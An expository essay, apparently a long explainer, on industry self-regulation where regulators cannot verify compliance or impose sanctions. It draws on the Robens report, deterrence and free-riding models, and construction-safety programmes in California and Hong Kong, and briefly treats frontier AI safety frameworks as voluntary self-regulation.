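# Industry self-regulation where regulators cannot verify compliance or impose sanctions

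## What is self-regulation, and what can a regulator be unable to do?

Self-regulation means that an industry or a firm writes, applies or enforces the rules on its own conduct. Doctors, lawyers, advertisers, stockbrokers and builders have worked under some version of it, and governments often prefer it to writing and policing detailed rules themselves. The usual case for self-regulation assumes that the state can still check on their conduct from time to time and intervene when something goes wrong, but sometimes the state can do neither.

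A safety inspector and two colleagues might cover a few thousand building sites in a large city, so most builders will finish the job before anyone visits. If she does visit a site and finds a scaffold without a guard rail, she can only write the builder a letter, because the law gives her no power to fine him or stop the work. For the other sites, she relies on a form on which each builder declares that he checks his scaffolds every week. The builders know she can't check whether this is true.

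### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

In *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the law-and-economics literature, Ogus (1997) places self-regulatory arrangements on two scales, independence from government and legal force. Independence ranges from rules private to a single firm to rules that a minister has approved. Legal force is strongest where a breach brings a legal penalty. It is weaker where a code of practice applies unless the firm can show that it met the same goal another way, and weaker still where a trade merely shuns members who break its norms or leaves compliance to each firm's choice. Ogus notes that lawyers usually reserve the term "self-regulation" for collective rules, by which a trade or profession binds its members. The wider sense, which includes a single company's promises about its own conduct, is more useful because those promises raise the same problems of checking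 and punishment.

Joseph Rees offers a coarser scheme that is easier to use. In *Reforming the Workplace*, he studied a Californian safety programme run jointly by unions, management and the state's safety agency. *Self-Regulation Amongst South African Contractors in Achieving Legislative Requirements* (Windapo, Umeokafor and Olatunji, 2018) summarises his scheme as based on who writes the rules and who enforces them.

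Under voluntary self-regulation, a firm or an industry writes and enforces its own rules with no outside involvement. Under mandated full self-regulation, private bodies still do both, but the government formally approves the programme so that it can monitor how well it works and change it if necessary. Under mandated partial self-regulation, either firms write the rules and public inspectors enforce them, or the state writes the rules and firms enforce them on themselves. Both mandated forms are delegated self-regulation, since the state has handed over rule-writing, enforcement or both.

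These labels describe the formal arrangement. If a government approves a programme but cannot monitor it, the programme is in practice voluntary. The boundary between self-regulation and no regulation is also unclear. Umeokafor (2016), in *Approaches, Drivers and Motivators of Health and Safety Self-Regulation*, disputes the common view that nobody regulates safety in Nigerian construction and argues that the industry regulates itself. An observer outside a building site might find it difficult to tell which view is right.

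The criminologist Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a much stronger system, in which the government would compel each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. A public agency would hear comments from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back as too lax. The company would set up its own inspection group, and public inspectors would mainly make sure that this group was independent and tough, partly by counting the offenders it had disciplined. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules would be a legal offence. Government inspectors would still inspect firms too small to afford their own inspection group.

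Braithwaite's model does not fit neatly into Rees's scheme, because the company does much of both jobs. Its distinguishing feature is that the state can check how the company does each job and punish it for failures. The city inspector lacks both abilities, so her government cannot use enforced self-regulation until it supplies them.

### Why states delegate

The most obvious reason is money. Braithwaite observes that no state can afford to check every workplace, set of accounts and product design, and he doubts that larger budgets would close the gap. His best figures come from American stockbroking. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a private body that policed its members under a federal statute, inspected 45% of them. In 1969 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, inspected 5.5% of the dealers who were not NASD members. The NASD's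 rate was about eight times the SEC's, a large gap even though the figures cover different years and different dealers and don't measure the quality of the inspections.

A company's own inspectors may also know more than the government's. Braithwaite visited the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, where headquarters sent a team twice a year, normally three inspectors, who arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors could also use methods closed to officials. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. Company inspectors got fuller answers too. An American executive said his firm told its officers to answer only what the Food and Drug Administration's inspectors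 asked and to volunteer nothing, whereas the firm's own inspectors could ask anyone anything. These accounts come from interviews with executives, and Braithwaite says the firms with such inspection teams were among the more reputable in the industry, so they show what self-inspection can be like at its best.

Ogus adds that a private body works less formally than a public agency, so it can amend its rules faster, and that its members usually pay for it rather than taxpayers. Ogus also argues that trust between those who make the rules and those who follow them lowers the cost of their dealings. Trust matters most where nobody can define good conduct precisely, as in advertising, and where an adversarial regulator might get worse results than a cooperative one.

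An industry may not use these advantages for the public's benefit. Ogus reviews considerable evidence that professions have used self-regulation to keep out newcomers and suppress price competition. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, and a self-regulating trade does not have to lobby for that outcome. Braithwaite himself cautions that companies may be more capable than government of policing their own conduct but no more willing to do so.

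### The Robens report

In 1970 the British government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review safety and health at work, and the committee reported in 1972. In *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, the Australian lawyer Payne (2018) sent the whole report to the Queensland parliament's Education, Employment and Small Business Committee (EESBC) to support a case for criminal penalties against employers who steal wages. This was an odd but fair use of the report, whose central recommendation was more self-regulation.

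About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain, and about half a million were being injured. The Robens committee blamed apathy above all, and thought the law added to it, because nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules had led managers and workers to regard safety as a matter for outside agencies. Some of the rules were obsolete, including a set for a process of making lead compounds that industry had abandoned. Many accidents involved no breach of the rules. When factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966, they could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations. The committee concluded that outside regulation had severe practical limits, and that policy should create the conditions for "more effective self-regulation".

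The same committee recorded that inspectors valued the threat of prosecution as "a potent sanction", along with the bad local publicity that a prosecution often brought. Factory inspectors told the committee that a visit nearly always turned up several breaches they could have taken to court, yet in 1970 they made some 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences. The average fine for safety and health offences under the Factories Act was £40, so the threat's force can hardly have come from the fines.

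The committee therefore asked for better enforcement powers. It wanted prosecution only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, with much higher maximum fines. For everything else it proposed an improvement notice, which an inspector could issue without going to court and which would carry a daily fine if the employer ignored it. A stronger prohibition notice would stop the use of a machine or a building if the employer had not fixed the problem in time. Inspectors would start with advice and hold penalties in reserve, an ordering that later scholars drew as an "enforcement pyramid".

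The committee found routine visits brief, superficial and usually unproductive. It wanted employers to inspect themselves over a large part of the field while public inspectors concentrated on serious problems. It therefore proposed to strengthen the state's power to punish but have the state check ordinary firms less. That may have been a sensible trade, given the staff available. The proposal correctly treats checking and punishing as separate.

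### Unable to verify, unable to sanction

Verification means using evidence the firm does not control to establish whether it did what it said. A regulator may be unable to do this because it has too few staff or the wrong expertise, because it has no right to enter the premises, or because nobody collects the data. A shortage of staff alone can prevent verification. Britain's Factory Inspectorate had about 450 general inspectors for roughly 400,000 premises, or nearly 900 premises per inspector, and aimed to give each factory a general inspection once every four years.

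When officials cannot check compliance, researchers often cannot either. Windapo and colleagues describe the enforcement of construction safety in South Africa as infrequent and ineffective, and report a high level of self-regulation among contractors, with an average score of about 80%. The score comes from a questionnaire about the firms' own practices. The researchers approached 617 firms, received 59 responses, mostly from directors and managers, and discarded 15 as too incomplete. The finding may be true, but like the builder's form about his scaffolds, it relies on what firms report about themselves.

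A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes for a breach, such as a fine, a stop order, expulsion from a trade body, or the loss of a licence, insurance or customers. A regulator may lack the legal power to impose one, or the penalty may be too small to matter to a firm. It may also have adequate power that nobody in charge is willing to use.

A regulator can have both abilities, only one of them, or neither, which gives four situations. Three of the examples below come from the Robens committee's evidence, and the one about securities dealers comes from Braithwaite.

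| | Able to sanction | Unable to sanction |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to verify** | British mines, about 1970: inspectors visited some mines as often as once a week, and could forbid the use of part of a mine at once if they saw immediate risk. | A London asbestos firm, 1953–1968: inspectors visited many times and conditions were known to be bad, but they won one prosecution and never sought a court order. |
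| **Unable to verify** | American securities dealers outside the NASD, 1969: the SEC could bar a dealer from the business, but inspected only 5.5% of them in a year. | British workplaces outside every safety statute, about 1970: some five million people worked in them, and no safety inspector had a statutory rule to enforce there. |

The asbestos firm fits its cell only with a qualification, because inspectors could ask a court to prohibit or restrict the use of plant or premises that put people at risk of injury. They made twelve such applications nationwide in 1970. The Robens committee thought these powers were too narrow and often too drastic for the case, and found that inspectors were wary of powers they had seldom used. Several of the firm's employees later won substantial damages for asbestosis, and it made little difference to them whether the inspectors had been unable to act or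 had simply not acted.

The SEC had the opposite problem. A regulator that can impose heavy penalties but makes few visits can punish breaches revealed by a complaint, a collapse or an accident, but it will miss most of the rest. The workplaces in the last cell include airports, schools and hospitals. Many of them may have been safe, but the state had no systematic way to find out.

### Inspection, audit and certification

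People use the words "inspection", "audit" and "certification" loosely. An inspection is a visit, usually by a public official with a legal right of entry, to see whether conditions on the day meet the rules. An audit is a more systematic examination of a firm's records, practices and organisation against a stated standard. The Robens committee described a safety audit as a planned and comprehensive survey of every aspect of how a workplace operates, and it had in mind audits that firms would carry out on themselves. An audit therefore need not involve an outsider, but in a third-party audit the examiner is neither the firm nor the state. Certification is a written statement that a firm, a product or a person meets a standard. It lets a customer or an insurer rely on somebody else's examination, so it is about as reliable as that examination.

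### Frontier AI safety frameworks

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, make promises that raise all of these questions. A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards it will apply. A typical framework names a few kinds of severe harm, such as help with making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. For each, it sets a capability threshold at which ordinary precautions would no longer be enough, and describes the tests that should reveal when a model is approaching it. It then lists the safeguards required at that threshold. Some protect the model from theft, and others limit what users can get it to do. The developer may also commit to delaying a release until the safeguards are in place. The framework usually names the people inside the company who make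 the decision. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, so this is voluntary self-regulation in Rees's sense unless a law gives someone else a role.

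## Why would a firm keep a promise nobody can check or punish?

A builder who promises to check his scaffolds every week, or an AI developer that promises to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, must spend money or lose time to keep the promise. Suppose first that the firm cares about nothing except costs. It will keep the promise only if

c ≤ p × q × F

where c is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that somebody checks, q is the chance that a check finds the breach, and F is the penalty. The right-hand side is the penalty that a firm should expect, on average, if it breaks its word.

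Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and the fine for not having it is $20 million. Inspectors check half the firms that should have it (p = 0.5), but its absence is hard to spot, so a check finds a breach only one time in five (q = 0.2). The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × $20 million, or $2 million, so a firm that considers only costs will go without the safeguard and save $8 million on average. To change that decision through fines alone, the government would have to raise the fine to $100 million. If inspectors had better access and found nine breaches in ten, a fine of about $22 million would be enough. Better checks may also be the only practical option, since a firm worth $30 million cannot pay a $100 million fine.

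Because the three factors multiply, the expected penalty is zero if any one of them is zero. A huge fine can make up for rare visits but not for a complete absence of visits, and weekly visits add nothing to the expected penalty if the inspector can only write a letter. In practice p is seldom zero, because a complaint or an accident can also reveal a breach. F can include lost customers, higher insurance premiums or a new law as well as fines. Someone other than the state might therefore be able to detect and punish breaches when the state can't.

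### Free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

A trade association is the obvious body to enforce such a promise, but it has few ways to punish its members. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, contrasts modern associations with older communities that punished members more harshly. In some New England lobster-fishing communities, people cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised members who broke their commercial code. A modern association can't destroy a member's property, and antitrust law stops its members from jointly boycotting a rival. Fines are likely to raise antitrust concerns too. The harshest penalty left is expulsion, and a firm can avoid any lesser one by resigning.

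A firm may also free ride by declining to join and letting others do the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns a profit of 100. Cutting emissions costs a firm the square of the number of units it cuts. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and if the firms don't achieve this voluntarily, it will tax every unit emitted at 4. Each firm would then cut two units and pay tax on the other eight, leaving it with a profit of 64. The table lists firm A's profit first, then firm B's.

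| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **A stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

A does better by staying out if B joins (100 rather than 96) and by joining if B stays out (84 rather than 64). So one firm joins and makes the whole cut of four units, and the other does nothing. The industry still meets the target, but at a total cost of 16 instead of the 8 it would have been if the firms had shared the work. Dawson and Segerson find a similar pattern with many firms, where a subgroup makes the cuts and the rest free ride.

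This is more hopeful than the usual story about free riding, but it depends on the tax. Without the tax, both firms earn 100 by staying out, and neither has any reason to join. If the tax is uncertain, a firm that expects the other to stay out will join only if it thinks the chance of the tax is above about 44%. The government also has to measure the industry's total emissions to know whether to impose the tax.

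Self-regulation can also suffer from adverse selection, in which dirty firms join and clean ones stay out. Suppose an association charges $2 million a year for membership and a badge. A clean firm has few lawsuits to fear, so the badge saves it only $1 million a year. A dirty firm expects many lawsuits, and the badge saves it $5 million a year by helping it argue in court that it took due care. (Lenox notes that following the industry's usual practices can support this defence even for a firm that pollutes more than the norm.) The association's code requires the dirty firm to install equipment that costs $10 million a year, but nobody checks, so the firm joins without installing it. The clean firm stays out because the fee exceeds its savings. If the association checked and expelled members without the equipment, the dirty firm would have to pay $12 million a year to save $5 million, so it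 would stay away. The badge would then begin to distinguish clean firms from dirty ones, and the clean firm might find it worth the fee.

Even if both firms join in good faith, membership can change how they behave. Suppose each spends $3 million a year on maintenance that lowers its chance of a serious accident by ten percentage points. An accident would cost $40 million in damages, so the maintenance saves $4 million on average, more than it costs. Membership then halves the damages by strengthening each firm's defence in court. The same maintenance now saves only $2 million, and a firm that considers only costs will drop it. This is moral hazard, in which protection against a loss makes people less careful to avoid it. Once one firm has cut back, normal practice in the industry is a little worse, so the other can cut back too and still claim that it took due care. Lenox reports signs of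 both adverse selection and moral hazard in Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's scheme, which expelled nobody in its first decade.

### Reputation, customers and insurers

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical firms' share prices fell too, according to analysts whom Lenox cites. An industry with a shared reputation has good reason to police itself, but each firm has a much weaker reason. Suppose a breach is expected to cost an industry $30 million in lost trust, shared among firms in proportion to their sales. A firm with a tenth of the sales would lose $3 million, too little to justify spending $10 million on compliance. A firm with half the sales would lose $15 million, so it would comply. This may be why the leading members of the scheme Lenox studied tended to be large firms with most of their business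 in the industry.

Customers and campaigners could punish the guilty firm directly if they could tell it apart from its rivals, but often they can't. Lenox argues that campaigners with poor information may attack a firm because it is large and visible rather than because it performs badly. A firm that publishes detailed figures about itself may only give them more to criticise.

Better public data can allow investors to punish firms. From 1987, American law required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the federal government published the figures. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) describes two studies of what followed. Hamilton found that the stock value of reporting firms fell by $4.1 million on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen found that the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions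 more than others in their industries. No regulator ordered this penalty, but investors could impose it only because the state had made the firms report.

An insurer might do better than a customer, because it can require inspections as a condition of the policy and raise the premium after a bad one. It would then be able to check and punish the firm, while the weak regulator can do neither. But an insurer that sets its premium from a form the firm filled in knows no more than the city inspector does from her scaffold declarations.

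### The threat of a law

A firm may keep its promise to avoid a future law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a firm negotiating with a regulator under the threat of legislation. They find that some agreement always suits both sides, and that the firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. For instance, if a law would cost a firm $30 million and has a 40% chance of passing, the firm should accept voluntary measures that cost up to $12 million, but only up to $6 million if the chance is 20%. With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

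In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the threat of a law comes from consumers, who can press for one but must first pay to organise. The firms move before them and can clean up just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. If organising is so expensive that consumers would never campaign, the firms do nothing. As it becomes cheaper, the firms have to clean up more to prevent a campaign. If it becomes very cheap, preventing one may cost the firms too much, so they do nothing voluntarily and fight the law instead. A government that subsidises consumer groups could therefore end up with less voluntary restraint, although it might get a law instead.

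They test the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that were then unregulated, using state-level US data. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with higher per-capita membership in two conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of manufacturing shipments, even after a statistical correction for any effect of pollution on membership. This fits the threat model, but the evidence is indirect. Places with many conservationists may also have employees and customers who dislike pollution, and the firms reported their own releases.

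Maxwell and colleagues assume in their model that the voluntary clean-up is binding, as it might be if a firm built it into its machinery. This assumption matters a great deal for promises that nobody can check, because a promise to inspect a scaffold every week, for example, is much easier to drop.

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, removes this assumption. In his model the agreement has no legal force, and the only punishment for breaking it is a law that comes later. A firm keeps its promise only if

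C(B) ≤ δ × [C(L) + x(L)]

where C(B) is the cost of the promise, C(L) is the cost of obeying the law, x(L) is what the firm would spend on lobbying to weaken it, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how heavily the firm weighs future costs. Suppose that the promise costs $10 million, that the law and the lobbying would cost $12 million together, and that δ is 0.7. The future punishment is worth only $8.4 million to the firm today, so it breaks the promise. It will still sign the agreement, because signing postpones a cost of $12 million. In fact a firm in this model is willing to sign any agreement at all, so its signature is no evidence that it means to comply.

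Lobbying has two opposite effects on voluntary agreements. If a legislature is open to lobbying, it will pass a weak law, which makes an agreement look better by comparison. But a weak law is also a weak punishment for breaking the agreement.

In all these models, the threatened law would cost the firm something, which is true only if the state could enforce it. A government without inspectors will still have none after the law passes unless the law also funds them. The legislature must also be able to notice if the promises fail. The threat of legislation is therefore most useful to a government that can observe an industry's overall results and could enforce a law, but would prefer not to supervise each firm.

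### Why a self-regulator may police its members too lightly

A private body may have plenty of inspectors and still use them sparingly. The NASD inspected securities dealers far more often than the SEC did, but it may still have inspected them less often than their customers would have wanted. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) explains why this might happen.

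In one model, a broker invests a customer's money and only the broker sees whether the investment did well. He can falsely report a poor result and keep the difference. The customer can rely on investigations and fines to keep him honest, or can offer him a success fee so large that cheating isn't worth the risk. A self-regulator acting in the brokers' interest decides how often to investigate poor results. If it investigates rarely, customers offer larger fees to prevent fraud, so brokers earn more and fraud doesn't increase. The self-regulator still does some policing, because customers who have to pay too much will take their money elsewhere.

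Now suppose that the government can investigate too, but at a higher cost because it has less information. If the self-regulator investigates too little, the government carries out the remaining investigations, customers bear the higher cost, and some of them leave the brokers. The self-regulator therefore does better to investigate exactly as often as the government would have by itself, so the government doesn't need to investigate.

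Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assign numbers to the model for a laboratory experiment. In their main version, a self-regulator without government oversight would investigate 32% of poor results and receive a pay-off of 17. The government would prefer 67%. If the self-regulator still chooses 32%, the government adds its own investigations and the self-regulator's pay-off drops to 10. If it chooses 67%, the government does nothing and the pay-off is 11, so the self-regulator does slightly better by policing strictly.

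They had 168 people in Prague play this game and some variants for ten rounds, half as self-regulators and half as governments. In the last few rounds, between 50% and 60% of pairs made the predicted choices, against the 11% expected by chance. The participants had tables of the pay-offs, so the experiment tests whether people can work out the best response to this threat. It is weaker evidence about trade bodies, which have to guess the pay-offs.

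The result also requires the government to see how strictly the self-regulator polices. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, drops that condition and lets the self-regulator announce one rate of investigation and carry out another. The self-regulator then stops investigating altogether and leaves the job to the government. His fairly modest remedy is for the government to check whether the self-regulator does what it announced, and punish it if not. But a government that can neither enforce the announced rate nor run its own investigations poses no threat, and the self-regulator can go back to the 32% that suits its members.

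Customers may not make up for a regulator's inability to check or punish firms. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) finds that a self-regulator's investigations can replace the penalties customers would otherwise impose through a broker's reputation, and leave customers worse off.

### Firms that obey without calculating

Many managers never estimate p or q. They follow the rules because they think a decent firm does, or because their engineers and safety officers learned certain standards in training and would be ashamed to drop them.

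The Robens committee's figures for British factories allow a rough test of the deterrence condition. Fines in 1970 totalled less than £120,000, or about 30 pence for each of the premises that the inspectors covered. If employers had considered only fines, hardly any would have spent a pound on compliance. It is hard to believe that they spent so little, although inspectors found breaches on nearly every visit.

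A defender of the condition can fairly reply that fines were a small part of F, because accidents also stop production, injured workers sue, and local newspapers report prosecutions. But if F also includes shame and a guilty conscience, the condition will fit any firm that complies, whatever its reasons, and can never be wrong. Restricting F to losses that an outsider could measure is more useful, because we can then see whether firms change their conduct when those losses change. A firm that obeys on principle should hardly respond.

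Suppose eight firms in ten obey on principle and the other two comply only when it benefits them. Average compliance will look good without enforcement, and the deterrence condition will apply only to those two. But they may still cause most of the harm, and they can undercut the other firms' prices by the amount they save on compliance. Lenox argues that firms which bear this cost for no financial return will lose out to cheaper rivals, and that shareholders will remove managers who sacrifice profits. He allows an exception for closely held private firms whose owners accept lower returns. His argument is most convincing where compliance is expensive and competition is fierce, and much less so where compliance costs almost nothing.

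Lenox is also sceptical that shaming and professional norms can keep bad performers out of a scheme, but his evidence comes from one industry in the early 1990s, a weak basis for a general conclusion. If willing compliance is common, clumsy enforcement could reduce it by eroding trust. The deterrence condition is probably useful as a warning about expensive promises in competitive industries, but a poor guide to how the average firm treats cheap, familiar duties.

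### Predictions to check against the evidence

Several predictions follow, and data from real industries could contradict any of them.

1. Where nobody checks or punishes, firms should neglect expensive duties much more than cheap ones. If firms comply mainly on principle, the cost should matter much less.
2. More inspections without penalties should change little, and so should higher penalties without inspections. Raising both should have a much larger effect than the sum of the two.
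3. A scheme that never expels anyone should attract poor performers, and its members should improve no faster than firms outside it. A scheme that checks its members and expels some of them should do better on both counts.
4. Large and prominent firms should do most of the work in a voluntary scheme, while many small firms stay out.
5. Voluntary effort should rise when a law looks likely and fall when the threat recedes.
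6. A self-regulator should police its members more strictly if the government can see what it does and is able to take over.

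## What happened when construction safety was left to builders?

Building sites are a hard test of these predictions, partly because the dangers move as the building goes up. In *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?*, Morantz points out that construction is the closest to a one-shot game of all the industries under American safety regulation, because the site, the work and the crew typically change with each project. A factory owner who misleads an inspector may face the same inspector again the next year, while a builder will have moved to another site by then.

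"Construction safety" can mean the safety of workers on a site or of the people who later use the building. California and Hong Kong both handed builders part of the inspector's job with the aim of protecting workers. In Hong Kong, different agencies handle the two kinds of safety. According to the Hong Kong Audit Commission's *Work safety at construction sites* (2005), the Labour Department inspects sites for dangers to workers, while the Buildings Department is mainly concerned with whether structures are sound.

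### Workers as inspectors in California

In 1979 Bechtel, which was building a nuclear power plant at San Onofre, California, signed a five-page agreement with the state's building unions and its safety agency, Cal/OSHA. The agency stopped its routine inspections of the site, and a committee of two employees and two managers became responsible for making sure the site followed Cal/OSHA's rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Relief From OSHA* reports that injuries fell by 40% over the next two years. The arrangement grew into the Cooperative Compliance Program, which Rees studied and which covered seven building sites and five companies.

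The state still wrote the rules, so the programme was partial self-regulation in Rees's sense. The agency had given up only its routine visits. When federal officials copied the programme in 1982, they said their inspectors would still come after a very serious accident, or if managers and workers could not settle a complaint.

A committee on the site can respond faster than an inspector in an office. Joe Barton, Bechtel's safety director, recalled telling an audience that Cal/OSHA took 17 days to respond to a complaint and that his people could be there in 17 minutes. He was promoting the idea, but his point is fair. McCaffrey (1984), in *Decentralizing Occupational Health and Safety Regulation*, reports critics' argument that most accidents involve momentary lapses, which an inspector would catch only by being there all the time.

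Workers are always on site and often know about a hazard before anyone else. William Ward, an official of the state's building unions, said that they usually keep quiet and that those who speak up are threatened with losing their jobs. Seats on the committee gave workers a right to speak. They also allowed some of the evidence about the site to come from people the firm did not fully control, which would not have been possible with a committee made up only of managers.

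The 40% fall is weak evidence by itself because the committee took over midway through the job, and the later stages of building a power plant may be safer than the earlier ones. Rees told the newspaper that each contractor had improved on its own record for comparable projects, which is a better comparison. But the programme admitted only contractors with exemplary safety records. Rees explained that the agency should "choose the good apples" and save its effort for the rest.

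Committees replaced routine inspections at these sites, and the contractors' safety records improved. The case shows that this is possible with willing unions and careful contractors. Finding out how much of the improvement the committees caused would require comparing these sites with similar ones that the agency kept inspecting. Even that comparison would reveal little about what an average builder would do with the same freedom.

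The contractors cared more about workers' compensation, the American system under which employers pay for injuries at work, than about OSHA inspections. Fewer injuries meant lower compensation costs. They had not joined to escape inspectors, and one contractor called OSHA a "bothersome gnat" from a financial point of view. The compensation system therefore provided the penalty (F in the deterrence condition) that the regulator could not.

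McCaffrey gives reasons to think this penalty is too small. Compensation usually replaces only part of a worker's lost wages, and people with occupational diseases rarely receive adequate compensation because they struggle to prove that their work made them ill. Firms therefore spend less on prevention than injuries cost workers. Safety managers are also at a disadvantage inside the firm, because failures in production or sales soon reduce its income, while putting off buying a guard rail probably won't.

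### What happened when the programme spread

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened its version to manufacturers and to employers without unions. In three years 66 companies applied and OSHA admitted 19. The deterrence condition helps explain the lack of interest. Karl Kronebusch, who had studied OSHA for Congress, told the Los Angeles Times that a factory could expect an inspection once every six or seven years, and that the average penalty for a serious violation was about $180. For a factory with one serious violation, an exemption from routine inspections saved about $30 a year in expected fines. McCaffrey cites a study that found a higher inspection rate for manufacturers with at least 100 employees, 29% in 1977, but even that would raise the saving to only $52. OSHA was also cutting back its inspections, which made the exemption worth even less.

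OSHA officials said the companies they admitted already had low accident rates and went on to lower them further. The head of the programme wanted firms that took pride in their safety, and she acknowledged there weren't many. Strict admission avoided the adverse selection that Lenox found signs of in the chemical industry's scheme, but it also meant the programme reached the firms that needed it least.

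Manufacturers in the federal scheme could choose a management-run version that did not require employees to take part in inspections, as long as managers gave them reports when asked. Employee participation in inspections had been the most useful feature of the San Onofre committee. A field representative of a chemical workers' union complained that the management-run version amounted to letting the company decide whether it was complying.

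Admission standards can slip too. The Center for Public Integrity's *California's safe workplaces include employers with spotty records* describes the state's later Voluntary Protection Program, which gives members in various industries public recognition and exempts them from some inspections. Every member's injury rate was supposed to be no worse than its industry's average, but an investigation found that officials had ignored this rule while membership nearly quadrupled in five years. The theory predicts this for a scheme that doesn't enforce its own entry conditions, although outsiders could at least use the injury rates to notice the problem. Cal/OSHA still offers four partnership programmes, some of which exempt members from routine enforcement inspections.

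Committees and safety plans can also exist mainly on paper. Since 1994 Pennsylvania has given firms a 5% discount on their workers' compensation premiums if they set up a joint safety committee that meets certain criteria. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) compared firms that took part with firms that did not. Injury rates fell no faster at the participating firms, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*. Among participants with available audit results, however, rates fell further where compliance with the criteria was good than where it was poor. These firms were not all builders, but the result is a warning about San Onofre, because a certificate that a committee exists is a poor guide to whether anyone listens to it.

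Since 1991 California has required employers to have an injury prevention programme, which includes inspecting their own workplaces. EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* reports that researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, found real but fairly small effects on safety. John Mendeloff, who led the study, thought the main reason was that inspectors often read the employer's written programme and looked no further. When inspectors did look further and found that a firm had failed to train its workers, fix hazards or investigate injuries, its injury rate fell on average by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors cited firms for such failures in only about 5% of inspections. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal, since inspectors are more likely to look further at a firm that has just had accidents. But it is plausible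 that a firm also takes its own plan more seriously after somebody has checked whether it follows it.

### Compulsory safety systems in Hong Kong

Hong Kong required all its larger builders to take part in self-regulation, whereas California let careful builders volunteer. In 1995 a government consultation paper recommended moving from enforcement to "safety management", with self-regulation as the ultimate goal. The resulting regulation came into force in April 2002 and listed fourteen elements of a safety management system, such as safety training, regular inspections for hazards and the investigation of accidents. Contractors with at least 100 workers, or with a project worth at least HK$100 million, had to adopt the first ten elements and have a registered auditor examine the system. Contractors with 50 to 99 workers had to adopt eight and carry out a less demanding "safety review".

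Contractors with fewer than 50 workers had no duties under the regulation. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Subcommittee on Factories and Industrial Undertakings (Safety Management) Regulation* (1999), one legislator wanted them to adopt at least four core elements. The government replied that the rules would burden small firms financially and greatly increase the demand for auditors.

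Hong Kong's inspectors were better placed than most to check on builders and punish them. The 124 Labour Department officers who inspected sites made about 47,700 inspections in 2004, or roughly 385 each. They could issue warnings and improvement notices, stop dangerous work immediately, or recommend prosecution. In the second half of 2004, the department brought one prosecution for every 42 site inspections, compared with fewer than one for every hundred visits by British factory inspectors in 1970. The regulation also created disciplinary boards that could cancel an auditor's registration.

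At first, the department told its officers to educate and persuade contractors about the new safety systems, and to punish only those who showed deliberate indifference. By September 2004 the officers had examined the systems of all 337 contractors that the regulation covered and had found 2,951 of the 3,120 required elements in place, a compliance rate of 95%. The rate covers management procedures, so it is weak evidence of how many scaffolds had guard rails.

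Officers from Hong Kong's Labour Department normally stopped inspecting a contractor's safety system once all its elements were in place and its audit results were satisfactory, though they continued ordinary site visits. The Audit Commission concluded that the department was relying heavily on the safety auditors. A contractor could appoint its own employee as auditor, as long as the employee's other duties did not prevent an effective audit. In 2003 the government's works bureau surveyed 241 public works contracts and found that 13% of the audits and reviews broke this independence rule because staff from the teams handling the contracts had carried them out. Contractors' employees from other teams may have done some of the remaining 87%. The Labour Department had no ready figures on how often auditors broke the rule. Its commissioner agreed to review auditors' independence regularly, but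 defended the use of in-house auditors as government policy.

The Audit Commission also found gaps in the ordinary inspections:

- **Finding the sites.** The law required contractors to notify the department within seven days of starting work, except on small or short jobs. In a random sample of 45 sites, 32 had complied. The department learned of six others only through accidents, complaints or similar means, on average 50 days after work began. It had prosecuted one contractor for this offence in three years, and a case in 2003 ended in a fine of HK$3,000.
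- **Visiting them.** In a sample of 32 files, the first inspection came on average 48 days after the contractor's notification, and in one case five months after it. One of the four offices that the Commission visited had a backlog of 461 inspections.
- **Checking the inspectors.** Supervisors were supposed to re-inspect some sites at random to verify their officers' reports. The heads of all four offices said that they never did so, because a site would have changed by the time they arrived.

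The supervisors had a point, because a scaffold that is missing a rail on Monday may have one by Thursday, or may be gone. Without good evidence from the day of the inspection, nobody can later establish whether the inspector or the builder was telling the truth. The department's officers put photographs and written observations in the case files, but only other officials who had not been at the site checked those files.

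Even so, the accident figures improved a great deal. The department counted accidents that killed a worker or kept one off work for more than three days.

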